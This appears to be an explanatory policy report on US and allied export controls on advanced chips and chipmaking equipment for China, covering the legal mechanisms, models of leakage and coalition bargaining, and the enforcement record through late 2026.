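# Coordinating semiconductor export controls across agencies and allied governments

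## What export controls are and why evasion moves from gap to gap

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to a given user or for a given use, without a government licence. Export controls cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips are dual-use because the processors that train a commercial AI model can also help an army design weapons or a spy agency break into networks. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The official aims are to slow Chinese progress in chips, computing and AI and to preserve the American lead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

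The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other governments have their own export control laws, and several of these governments matter almost as much as the United States because American firms make only some of the machines a chip factory needs.

### Items, users and uses

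BIS can tie a licence requirement to the thing sold, to the buyer, or to what the buyer will do with it.

Controls on items start from a technical description. Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes goods, software or know-how and specifies which destinations require a licence, and a manufacturer can check its product against the entry. A countrywide control requires a licence for sales to any buyer in a country. Since December 2024, BIS has had such a control on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors.

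The main control on users is BIS's *Entity List*, which names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. It includes Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design group, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. By 2026 BIS could also list an address with a high risk of diversion, the illegal rerouting of a controlled item to a forbidden user or country.

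Controls on uses depend on what the seller knows. A machine that needs no licence for a factory making older chips may need one if the seller knows it will help make advanced chips. The newest example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

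Controls on items are the easiest to apply because the specification sheet shows whether an item is covered, but they also block sales to harmless customers. Controls on users and uses allow those sales, but they require knowing who the buyer is and what happens after delivery. American policy has leaned towards preserving sales. Steinfeld (2025) observes that governments have historically kept controls as narrow as they could to avoid handicapping domestic producers, and the US chip controls generally follow that principle. They combine countrywide controls on a few of the most sophisticated tools with stricter controls on certain named factories and uses.

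A licence is BIS's permission for an export that would otherwise be illegal, and the regulations set how sceptically BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this as "effectively barring" the sale. Under case-by-case review, BIS could decide either way. Washington can therefore loosen a control without removing the licence requirement, by changing how BIS reviews applications. BIS did this on 15 January 2026 for sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

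The Entity List is not an embargo either, because BIS can license exports to the companies on it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, which was already on the list, and SMIC, which BIS added in December 2020.

### How American rules apply to foreign goods

A machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands can still need an American licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over everything in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and two classes of foreign product. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (text current on 17 August 2026) defines these categories.

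The first class covers foreign-made products whose share of controlled US content exceeds a limit called the de minimis threshold. The exporter calculates that share. The threshold is 25% of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries. A $10 million machine bound for China would exceed it with $3 million of controlled American parts but not with $2 million.

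For some chipmaking equipment, the threshold is zero. This applies to certain lithography machines (which print circuit patterns) bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country has put the same machine on its own control list. For other listed types of equipment, one American chip of a specified kind can be enough to bring a machine bound for China under US rules.

The second class is defined by how the product was made. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. BIS tells exporters that the version for listed companies covers a foreign item if the item itself, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified technology or software. In 2020 BIS applied this rule to Huawei, so a foundry in Taiwan that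 made Huawei's chips on American machines needed permission from Washington. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment and exempted countries whose policies were in line with its own.

A sale that comes under US rules needs a licence only if a specific control on the item, the user or the use requires one.

These claims of jurisdiction give Washington a great deal of leverage because American inputs are hard to avoid. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron uses American designs, software or components in every tool it ships. If the threshold for American content were zero across the board, Washington could stop sales of Dutch and Japanese machines to listed Chinese factories at will. The same analysts warn that this would do serious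 diplomatic damage.

### Who makes chips, and who makes the machines

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, design advanced chips with specialised software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, which is part German. They own no chip factories and send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to order. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A separate group of manufacturers makes the memory. In 2023, SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, had 53% and 38% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the American firm Micron had 9%, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

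Foundries and memory makers buy their chipmaking equipment mainly from five companies:

| Company | Home country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition and etching machines |
| Lam Research | United States | Deposition and etching machines |
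| KLA | United States | Measuring and inspection instruments |

Every negotiation over these controls involves both the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and the newest generation, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. DUV machines can do some of the work of EUV machines if a manufacturer splits one fine pattern into several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. This is slow and wasteful, but SMIC used it to make the 7-nanometre processor found in a Huawei phone in September 2023, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre limit the American controls aimed to enforce.

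Only a few governments matter because only a few countries have such firms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. If Washington, The Hague and Tokyo all refuse to sell a type of machine, China has to build its own or make do with what it already has. If one of them keeps selling, its companies can take the sales the others gave up. These legal replacement sales are called backfill. Patel and colleagues give the example of cryogenic etching, a step in making the latest flash memory. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron sell tools for it, so an American ban on Lam alone would leave the Chinese market to Tokyo Electron. Taiwan and South Korea hold a similar position in finished chips and memory.

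### Whack-a-mole

Patel and colleagues took their title from whack-a-mole, the fairground game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up elsewhere. Journalists use the phrase too. *US takes game of anti-China whack-a-mole to another level* (Bicheno, 2025) applies it to a batch of rules designed to close gaps in earlier ones. Here it means that when a rule closes one route to a controlled item, trade moves to the open route that offers the buyer the best combination of price, quality and risk. Regulators have to define what a rule covers, whether by performance figure, company name or country, so anyone who reads it can work out which routes are still open.

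Nvidia's chips for China are a clear example. In October 2022 BIS controlled exports of the company's A100 and H100 processors, using a test that combined processing power with the speed of the link between chips. Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, which brought both models under the controls. Nvidia then released the H20. In 2025 BIS required a licence for that chip too, and Nvidia began work on another, the B30.

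Sometimes a change in how the rules measure a chip is enough to open a gap. The Chinese memory maker CXMT made chips with features small enough to fall under the 2022 controls. Patel and colleagues report that the 2023 rules measured those features differently, which put the same manufacturing process just on the permitted side of the limit.

Nvidia sold the A800 legally, whereas a trader who smuggles controlled chips to China through a third country without a licence commits an offence. Both count as leakage, which is the part of a withheld supply that the target obtains anyway, legally or illegally. The term "whack-a-mole" describes where trade goes but not how much gets through, and the substitutes may be much worse than the originals. Patel and colleagues harshly criticise the gaps, but they judged in October 2024 that the controls had slowed China and that China's most advanced processors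 were about five years behind TSMC's.

### Three seams

The evasion routes that stay open tend to lie where one rule or authority stops and another begins. These gaps occur between companies, between agencies and between countries.

The gap between companies exists because a listing covers only the firms, and sometimes only the parts of firms, that BIS has named, so an unlisted affiliate can keep buying. SMIC had two factories side by side, one on the Entity List and the other free to import equipment for older chips. An automated overhead track could carry silicon wafers between them, so in practice they were a single plant. Founders can also set up a new company faster than officials can list it, which is why McGuire (2025) told Congress that measures against named entities cannot on their own keep pace with China's corporate structures.

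BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which expanded the list's reach by more than 20,000 companies, according to The Wire China. It has since suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). For advanced AI chips, however, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

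Gaps arise between agencies because one may hold information that another has to act on. BIS shares responsibility for controls with the State Department, which licenses weapons exports, the Treasury, which runs sanctions, and two bodies that control nuclear technology. BIS warns exporters in its regulations that a single item can fall under more than one programme. Intelligence agencies may learn who is behind a buyer, but they don't issue licences. Even a warning that reaches the right office may not lead to action. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to some experts, Huawei was making its Ascend AI chips at factories that others had brought to BIS's attention but that BIS had not listed. Until December 2024, BIS also kept AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, on its register of pre-approved buyers, who can receive certain goods without individual licences.

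Gaps between countries come from differences in law. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands had broadly matched the American countrywide controls, but not the Entity List or the controls on end uses. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, allies have also declined to copy the extraterritorial reach of US law, so their companies can trade with China through subsidiaries in other countries. American firms found a similar route. Before the December 2024 rules, Lam could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but it could legally sell the identical part from Malaysia as long as no US person took part.

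Officials usually propose alignment as the remedy, meaning that allied governments have controls with the same practical effect, whatever their legal form. The main bill for this in Congress is the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and get allies to align theirs. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, covers the bill's introduction.

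### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2023 | The Netherlands agrees to restrict exports of its most advanced DUV machines | CSIS |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds and adds detail to the equipment controls | Congressional Research Service |
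| December 2024 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, controls high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more entities | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China | Congressional Research Service |
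| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | BIS |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | BIS |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act | FDD |
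| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that its AI chip licences cover Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tech Times |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |

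## The theory of leakage: when one government's control fails

A government can order its own companies to stop selling a product, but the buyer still wants it and will look for another source. How much of the lost supply the buyer can replace depends on who else makes the product, whether their governments also restrict sales, how fast officials spot new intermediaries, and how much warning the buyer had. Small models with invented numbers show how each factor works, and research on sanctions and older trade controls gives some idea of how well the models fit reality.

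### Backfill and foreign availability

The leakage rate is the share of the withheld value that other sources replace. It can be very low when the goods have a sole supplier. Suppose one country's firm makes every machine of a certain type and would have sold $800 million worth to the target country this year. Its government bans the sales, but smugglers and second-hand dealers still get $40 million worth through. The leakage rate is 40 divided by 800, or 5%.

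Now give the firm three foreign rivals. In this second illustration, the target's factories buy $2 billion worth of machines a year: $800 million from country A, $700 million from B, $300 million from C and $200 million from D. Any supplier can raise its sales to the target by half within a year. If A alone bans sales, the other three add $350 million, $150 million and $100 million, replacing $600 million of the missing $800 million. The leakage rate is 75%, and the factories go short of only a tenth of what they wanted. The picture changes as B and then C impose the same ban:

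| Countries withholding (illustrative) | Value withheld | Value replaced | Leakage rate | Shortfall as share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800m | $600m | 75% | 10% |
| A and B | $1,500m | $250m | 17% | 63% |
| A, B and C | $1,800m | $100m | 6% | 85% |

B's decision matters so much because, when it joins, B gives up its existing sales as well as its backfill. If C and D joined A but B stayed out, the shortfall would be 48%, less than A and B achieve together. A coalition needs the countries with large market shares more than it needs many members.

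In general, if *s* is the coalition's share of the market and *g* is the fraction by which outsiders can expand their sales, the leakage rate is *g*(1 − *s*)/*s*, up to a maximum of 100%. If outsiders can double their sales (*g* = 1), a coalition with half the market or less denies the target nothing. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) cites a similar threshold from trade theory: for interchangeable goods, only a country with more than half of the world's productive capacity can worsen the terms on which the target trades. Drezner adds that few countries ever have that share and none keeps it for long.

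The leakage calculation should use prices from before the control. If smugglers charge double, $40 million buys only $20 million worth of machines at those earlier prices. The calculation should also discount substitutes that work less well.

In US law, this problem is called foreign availability. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set four tests for it. The item must be "available-in-fact", come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality. Under the same regulations, BIS gathers evidence from other departments and industry, then recommends a finding to the Secretary of Commerce.

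According to International Business-Government Counsellors, American officials recognised after the Second World War that US controls would not work on goods freely available elsewhere. An earlier export statute, reproduced on the legal website Justia, called foreign availability a "fundamental concern" and directed officials to eliminate it through negotiation where possible. The current law, in the U.S. Code, describes multilateral controls as the most effective and unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* adds that without coordination, American exporters lose business to competitors who are freer to sell.

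BIS's October 2022 rules on chipmaking equipment came close to the sole-supplier case. The CSIS paper *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that 11 types of advanced machine covered by those rules had no foreign substitute.

### Chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why supply is so concentrated in some markets. They argue that global networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, partly because newcomers gain most by joining what everyone else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one observer can watch everyone.

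Farrell and Newman's main examples show that a state's control over a network depends on law as well as market structure. SWIFT, a messaging service based near Brussels, connected about 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. The United States and its allies could use it both to collect information and to cut other countries off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies cut other countries off. The oil market has too many sellers for any single point of control. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs jurisdiction over the hubs and domestic institutions that can exploit them. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

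Chipmaking equipment, with five main suppliers in three countries, is less concentrated than SWIFT but more concentrated than oil. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to try to gain jurisdiction over the hubs abroad. Any judgment of how well the theory fits chips is an inference, because Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet and described their case studies as a "plausibility probe".

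*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". The system must be contained because a target that can leave it has no reason to give way.

Dallas warns in *Rethinking Export Controls* that a high market share can be a "mirage" chokepoint. American firms dominate chip-design software and several types of machine, but Dallas argues that this gives Washington leverage only if the supply chain is linear and China cannot reach its strategic ends without the final product. Chinese engineers may redesign a product or reach the same end with a different technology. SMIC, for example, made 7-nanometre chips on older DUV machines, a route that officials would have missed if they had asked only whether anyone else sold EUV machines.

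### Why partner governments keep selling

If a coalition works so much better than a single country, its members still need a reason to stay in it. Suppose countries A and B each have one firm that sells to the target. If both sell, each country earns a profit of 2. If only one sells, it takes the other's customers and earns 4. If both withhold, they earn no profit but each gains 3 in security. A ban by one country alone brings no security, because the other replaces everything. These illustrative assumptions give the following payoffs:

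| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A sells** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by selling. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B withholds, and 2 rather than 0 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Drezner describes enforcing multilateral sanctions in the same terms.

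A side payment can make the deal work if one government cares more about the target than the other does. If A's security gain rises from 3 to 6, A wants to withhold as long as B does, but B still prefers to sell. If A pays B 1.5 for withholding, B gets 4.5 instead of 4, and A keeps 4.5 instead of the 2 it gets when both sell. Any payment between 1 and 4 would leave both better off, so they may haggle over the amount. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon separates this bargaining stage from the enforcement stage, when governments must keep to what they agreed. Jordan and Turkey received such payments for joining the sanctions on Iraq.

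Penalties work differently. Under the original payoffs, a fine of 2 for selling while the other country withholds cuts the lone seller's payoff from 4 to 2, so neither country gains by breaking a deal that the other is keeping. But if A expects B to sell, A still does better by selling too, and the same is true for B. With the fine, the deal therefore depends on whether each government trusts the other to withhold.

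American law has used both threats and rewards to get other countries to cooperate with export controls. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate with controls on the Soviet bloc. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the exemptions in the December 2024 rules rewarded countries with matching policies. McGuire wants to suspend those exemptions as a penalty until allies adopt fully matching restrictions. Drezner is sceptical of such threats because a coalition that has promised to punish defectors may no longer want to after a country defects.

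Repeated dealing can hold a coalition together without payments or fines. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each withholds until the other sells, after which both sell for good. A country that breaks the deal gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). Let *d* be the weight it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. The country gains overall from breaking the deal only if *d* is below one half. If its partner takes two years to notice the sales, the country gains 1 in each of those years before losing anything, and the threshold rises to about 0.71. Slow monitoring can therefore break a deal that would otherwise last. An election that might end the arrangement can do the same, because it lowers the weight each side gives to future payoffs.

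### Evidence from sanctions

The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union in 1980 shows how quickly a coalition can collapse. Drezner recounts that eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days Moscow offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina withdrew its support and in April signed a five-year sales agreement. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

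Statistical studies of sanctions kept finding no link, or a negative one, between international cooperation and success, although most analysts assumed that sanctions needed international support. Drezner tested several explanations on cases from 1914 to 1990. Targets made smaller concessions to coalitions than to countries acting alone, unless an international organisation backed the coalition, in which case the concessions were larger. Drezner's explanation is that targets wait for an informal coalition to fall apart, whereas an organisation reassures its members that the others are holding firm and gives them an excuse to resist lobbying at home. Drezner also argues that a single determined country can be more convincing than a shaky group.

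Later work supports part of this. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used a larger set of cases from 1971 to 2000 that included threats as well as imposed sanctions. They tested every combination of 18 factors that other scholars had proposed, 262,143 models in all. Only two factors predicted success at every stage whatever else the model contained: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. Their review of earlier studies lists positive, negative and null results for the number of countries taking part. The type of organisation may matter too. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute* (2014) argues that small bodies such as the EU should be better at securing their members' cooperation than large ones such as the United Nations.

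These results are hard to apply directly to chips because sanctions researchers define success as a change in the target's policy, while the chip controls aim mainly to deny China a capability, whether or not Beijing concedes anything. The cost to the target is therefore a better measure of the controls than its concessions. In Drezner's data, these costs rose with the level of cooperation, even without an international organisation. An informal coalition may therefore be useful for denial even if it is poor at extracting concessions, provided it lasts. That condition matters for the arrangement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which began in January 2023 as a "mutual understanding" without a formal commitment, according to Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026).

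### Listing lag

Even a solid coalition has to keep up with companies formed after it wrote its rules. Suppose traders set up front companies at a steady rate and officials take *T* months to list each one. The number active at any time is the monthly rate multiplied by *T*. As an illustration, if traders set up 4 a month and listing takes nine months, 36 are active at any time, because every front from the past nine months is still trading and every older one is on the list.

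Officials could respond with a single large batch of listings or by listing each new company sooner. The number of active fronts would develop as follows:

| Policy (illustrative) | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| List all 36 in one batch, keep the nine-month lag | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
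| Cut the lag to three months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The batch produces an impressive announcement and eliminates the problem at first, but after nine months the problem is back to its old size. The shorter lag permanently reduces it by two thirds. In the long run, officials list four companies a month under either policy, so the faster system does not need a much longer list.

Faster listing can also discourage people from founding fronts at all. If a front costs $3 million to set up and earns $1 million a month (again illustrative), its owner makes a $6 million profit if it is listed after nine months but only breaks even if it is listed after three. A well-funded buyer might replace every front as soon as officials list it, which would keep 36 active, and the assumption of a steady rate would no longer hold. Faster listing would then stop no purchases directly, but the buyer would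 have to found 12 companies a month instead of 4, raising its set-up costs from $12 million to $36 million a month.

Of the nine-month lag, perhaps four months pass before an intelligence agency notices a front, three more before the evidence reaches the listing body, and two before that body decides. If the agencies shared evidence at once, the lag would fall to six months and the number of active fronts to 24, without any new legal powers. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect is relevant because a company that supplies most of the world's chip factories sees orders and service requests that no customs office sees. An ownership rule such as the suspended Affiliates Rule would eliminate the lag for subsidiaries with visible owners, but someone would still have to find the fronts that hide their owners. Rogowsky counts the slow pace of BIS's listings among the weaknesses of American policy.

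### Stockpiling and domestic substitutes

Rogowsky also observes that BIS signals its policies in advance, which allows Chinese companies to stockpile. For example, a factory that uses ten machines a year might learn of a ban twelve months ahead and buy 30 that year, leaving 20 to cover the next two years. The ban would then leave it short only from the third year, by ten machines a year. But because sales fell from 30 to zero when the ban began, comparing the years just before and after would suggest that the ban withheld 30 machines a year. The leakage rate therefore needs a baseline from before companies expected the ban.

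Stockpiling works best for goods that last, stay useful and run without the maker's help. A machine that depends on the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts is harder to stockpile, so a ban on servicing can reduce the value of an existing stockpile.

Negotiating with allies gives the target more warning. In the earlier illustration, A could act alone without notice and leave the target $200 million short each year. Alternatively, A could spend a year persuading B, while all four suppliers raised their sales by half and the target built up a $1 billion reserve. The joint ban would then create a shortfall of $1.25 billion a year, but the reserve would cover about the first ten months. A little more than two years after the talks began, the joint ban would have denied the target more in total than the unilateral one. Under these assumptions, a coalition is worth a fairly long wait. A government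 can also do both, as Washington did when it acted alone in October 2022 and brought in the Dutch and Japanese afterwards, but its own firms bear the losses until the allies join.

An export control gives the target more reason to build its own version of the restricted product. Suppose, for illustration, that a domestic toolmaker would have to spend $500 million to develop a substitute. While factories can still buy the foreign original, the toolmaker expects to earn $50 million a year and needs ten years to recover its money. After a ban, it expects $250 million a year and needs two. Even a sole supplier's control can therefore leak more over time. Farrell and Newman expected this kind of response, and they write that the American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, appears to have made Beijing reconsider its dependence on foreign chips.

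CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* disputes the common criticism that Washington has created its own competitors, noting that China had an official policy of reducing its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment before the American controls of April 2018. BIS likewise dates the Chinese goal of an "independent and controllable" chip industry back decades (Federal Register, 2024). This history shows that the controls did not give Beijing the idea, but not how much they sped up China's effort, because a ban stops factory managers from ignoring a government target and buying better foreign machines.

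The evidence on innovation is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one CSIS study that warns of Chinese firms designing American technology out of their products or designing around it, and another that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. It also cites a Brookings article arguing that scarce chips may be accelerating Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. That argument is plausible, but efficient methods also help companies with plenty of chips, so they need not narrow the gap.

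Allied companies can also substitute. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that fears American jurisdiction has a reason to replace its American parts, which would weaken the rules on US content. Farrell and Newman see allies as a more serious threat to American network power than adversaries are, because allies control important hubs or could build credible alternatives.

### When a unilateral control holds

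One government's control can hold for a time if all of these conditions are met:

- **It reaches nearly all of the supply.** The government needs jurisdiction over the producers, either because they are at home or because its extraterritorial rules work in practice. McGuire argues that the American ones have proved effective. Dallas quotes a more cautious view from Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, who told the Senate that the United States rarely has a monopoly over a commercial technology and could seldom keep one for long.
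- **Outsiders cannot expand or copy quickly.** American controls on encryption failed this test in the 1990s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software until Washington largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, whereas a new supplier of lithography machines needs factories, specialised parts and years of experience.
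- **The target has no other route to the same end.** Stockpiles, redesigned products and older machines can each provide one.
- **The government enforces the rule against its own firms.** Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, show with a game-theoretic model that governments often have reasons not to, since strict enforcement can make their companies less competitive.

The last condition complicates the rule that a larger market share is better. In Bapat and Kwon's model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firm has a moderate share of the target's market compared with its foreign competitors. The model also predicts that governments tend to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success. If the same is true of export controls, the ones governments adopt will look less effective than export controls could be.

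The aim of a control determines how long the conditions have to last. Dallas cites a judgement that American controls on commercial satellites were "at best a tool of delay", because China found other sources of talent and technology. That was a failure if the aim was to stop China from ever building satellites. The chip controls aim to preserve a lead, so a delay of several years could be quite valuable, especially while the technology is advancing quickly.

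## The enforcement record: listed companies, new affiliates and smuggled chips

The front companies and slow listings in the models above also occur in practice. BIS publishes every addition to the Entity List, so anyone can see how long officials took to name a company. Criminal charges against alleged smugglers often also show who knew about a sale and when. Unless a defendant has pleaded guilty, the smuggling accounts below are prosecutors' allegations.

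### Listing companies one at a time

BIS started the Entity List in 1997 and at first used it mostly for front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. Hull (2023), who was acting head of BIS in 2019 and 2020, describes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* how the list came to include some of China's largest companies. An early case was ZTE, which BIS listed in 2016 for re-exporting American goods to Iran. ZTE settled with the Justice Department and came off the list in 2017 (Steinfeld, *Chips, China and Choke Points*).

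In May 2019 BIS listed Huawei and more than 60 of its affiliates. Suppliers soon found they could legally keep selling to Huawei by moving production out of the United States. BIS responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and it listed another 38 affiliates that August. By April 2023 it had added more than 100 Huawei-related entities, according to Hull, and the list contained 631 parties based in China. These totals don't show how fast Huawei was creating new companies, because they include affiliates that had existed all along.

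BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 on much easier terms. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, which excluded most of what a chip factory buys. CSIS quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that most of the machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure at 7 nanometres could plausibly serve a 28-nanometre production line as well. A machine with a credible use in making older chips is not "uniquely required" for newer ones. This probably helps explain why BIS approved so many exports to SMIC in the months after the listing.

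The 140 additions of December 2024 included companies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China. Industry sources had told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the flash-memory maker YMTC were using a network of shell companies and partner firms in China to deceive American exporters and keep buying equipment. But such listings do not cover affiliates that officials have not found or have decided not to list. For example, some experts believe Huawei was having its Ascend chips made in unlisted factories.

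Hull calls the evasion of listings "corporate shell games". BIS listed the server maker Inspur in March 2023, and within weeks the press reported that the company was getting around the listing. BIS listed two companies in the genetics group BGI in July 2020 but did not add three more subsidiaries until March 2023. The regulations allow BIS to list a company for what it might do, but in Hull's experience nearly every listing punished something that had already happened.

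### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 was meant to end the reliance on names. It extended each listing to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms. Listed owners' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a joint venture in which one listed company owns 30% and another owns 25%. An exporter who knows that a buyer has a listed owner, but not how large the stake is, must find out or apply for a licence.

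The case for the rule is that sales to a new subsidiary need a licence from the day it exists, even if it has not yet been listed. Hull suggested in 2023 that BIS look for a way to cover related parties more completely.

Exporters objected mainly to the work of identifying which companies the rule covered. Checking a name against a published list takes minutes, but the rule covered more than 20,000 companies that the list doesn't name. Chinese ownership records can be hard to obtain. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its staff. Hull, by contrast, concludes from the raid that if Beijing obstructs background checks, Washington should demand more proof before it lets sensitive goods go to China.

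The compliance objection is weaker for large companies than for small ones. The US Treasury has long applied a similar 50% test to financial sanctions, so banks and multinationals already pay for ownership databases and staff to search them, but a distributor with a dozen employees may not. The threshold is also crude, because it covers a majority-owned subsidiary that makes something harmless but not a company that a listed shareholder controls with a 49% stake.

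The rule's timing drew further complaints. Congress has exempted BIS from the usual duty to consult before issuing such rules, and this one took effect immediately. BIS invited comments afterwards, but said in its November 2026 notice that it had not yet considered them and would do so in later rulemaking.

Diplomacy stopped the rule before its effects could become clear. The rule reached Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese owner, among other companies. Beijing was furious, and The Wire China put the Entity List at the centre of a "sudden and dramatic deterioration" in relations in October 2025. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of that month, and BIS suspended the rule from 10 November, initially for a year. Four days before the year ran out, BIS filed an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

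The rule was therefore in force for only about six weeks, too short a time to show whether it would have reduced sales to listed groups. Exporters now have to plan for its possible return in January. The rule would have done little about two of the smuggling cases below, in which the alleged exporters were Californian businesses with no reported listed owner.

### A TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor

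In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see who made them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. According to CSIS, the 2020 rule on Huawei barred TSMC from making chips that Huawei designed.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But it had been making a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company not on the Entity List. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the list in January 2025.

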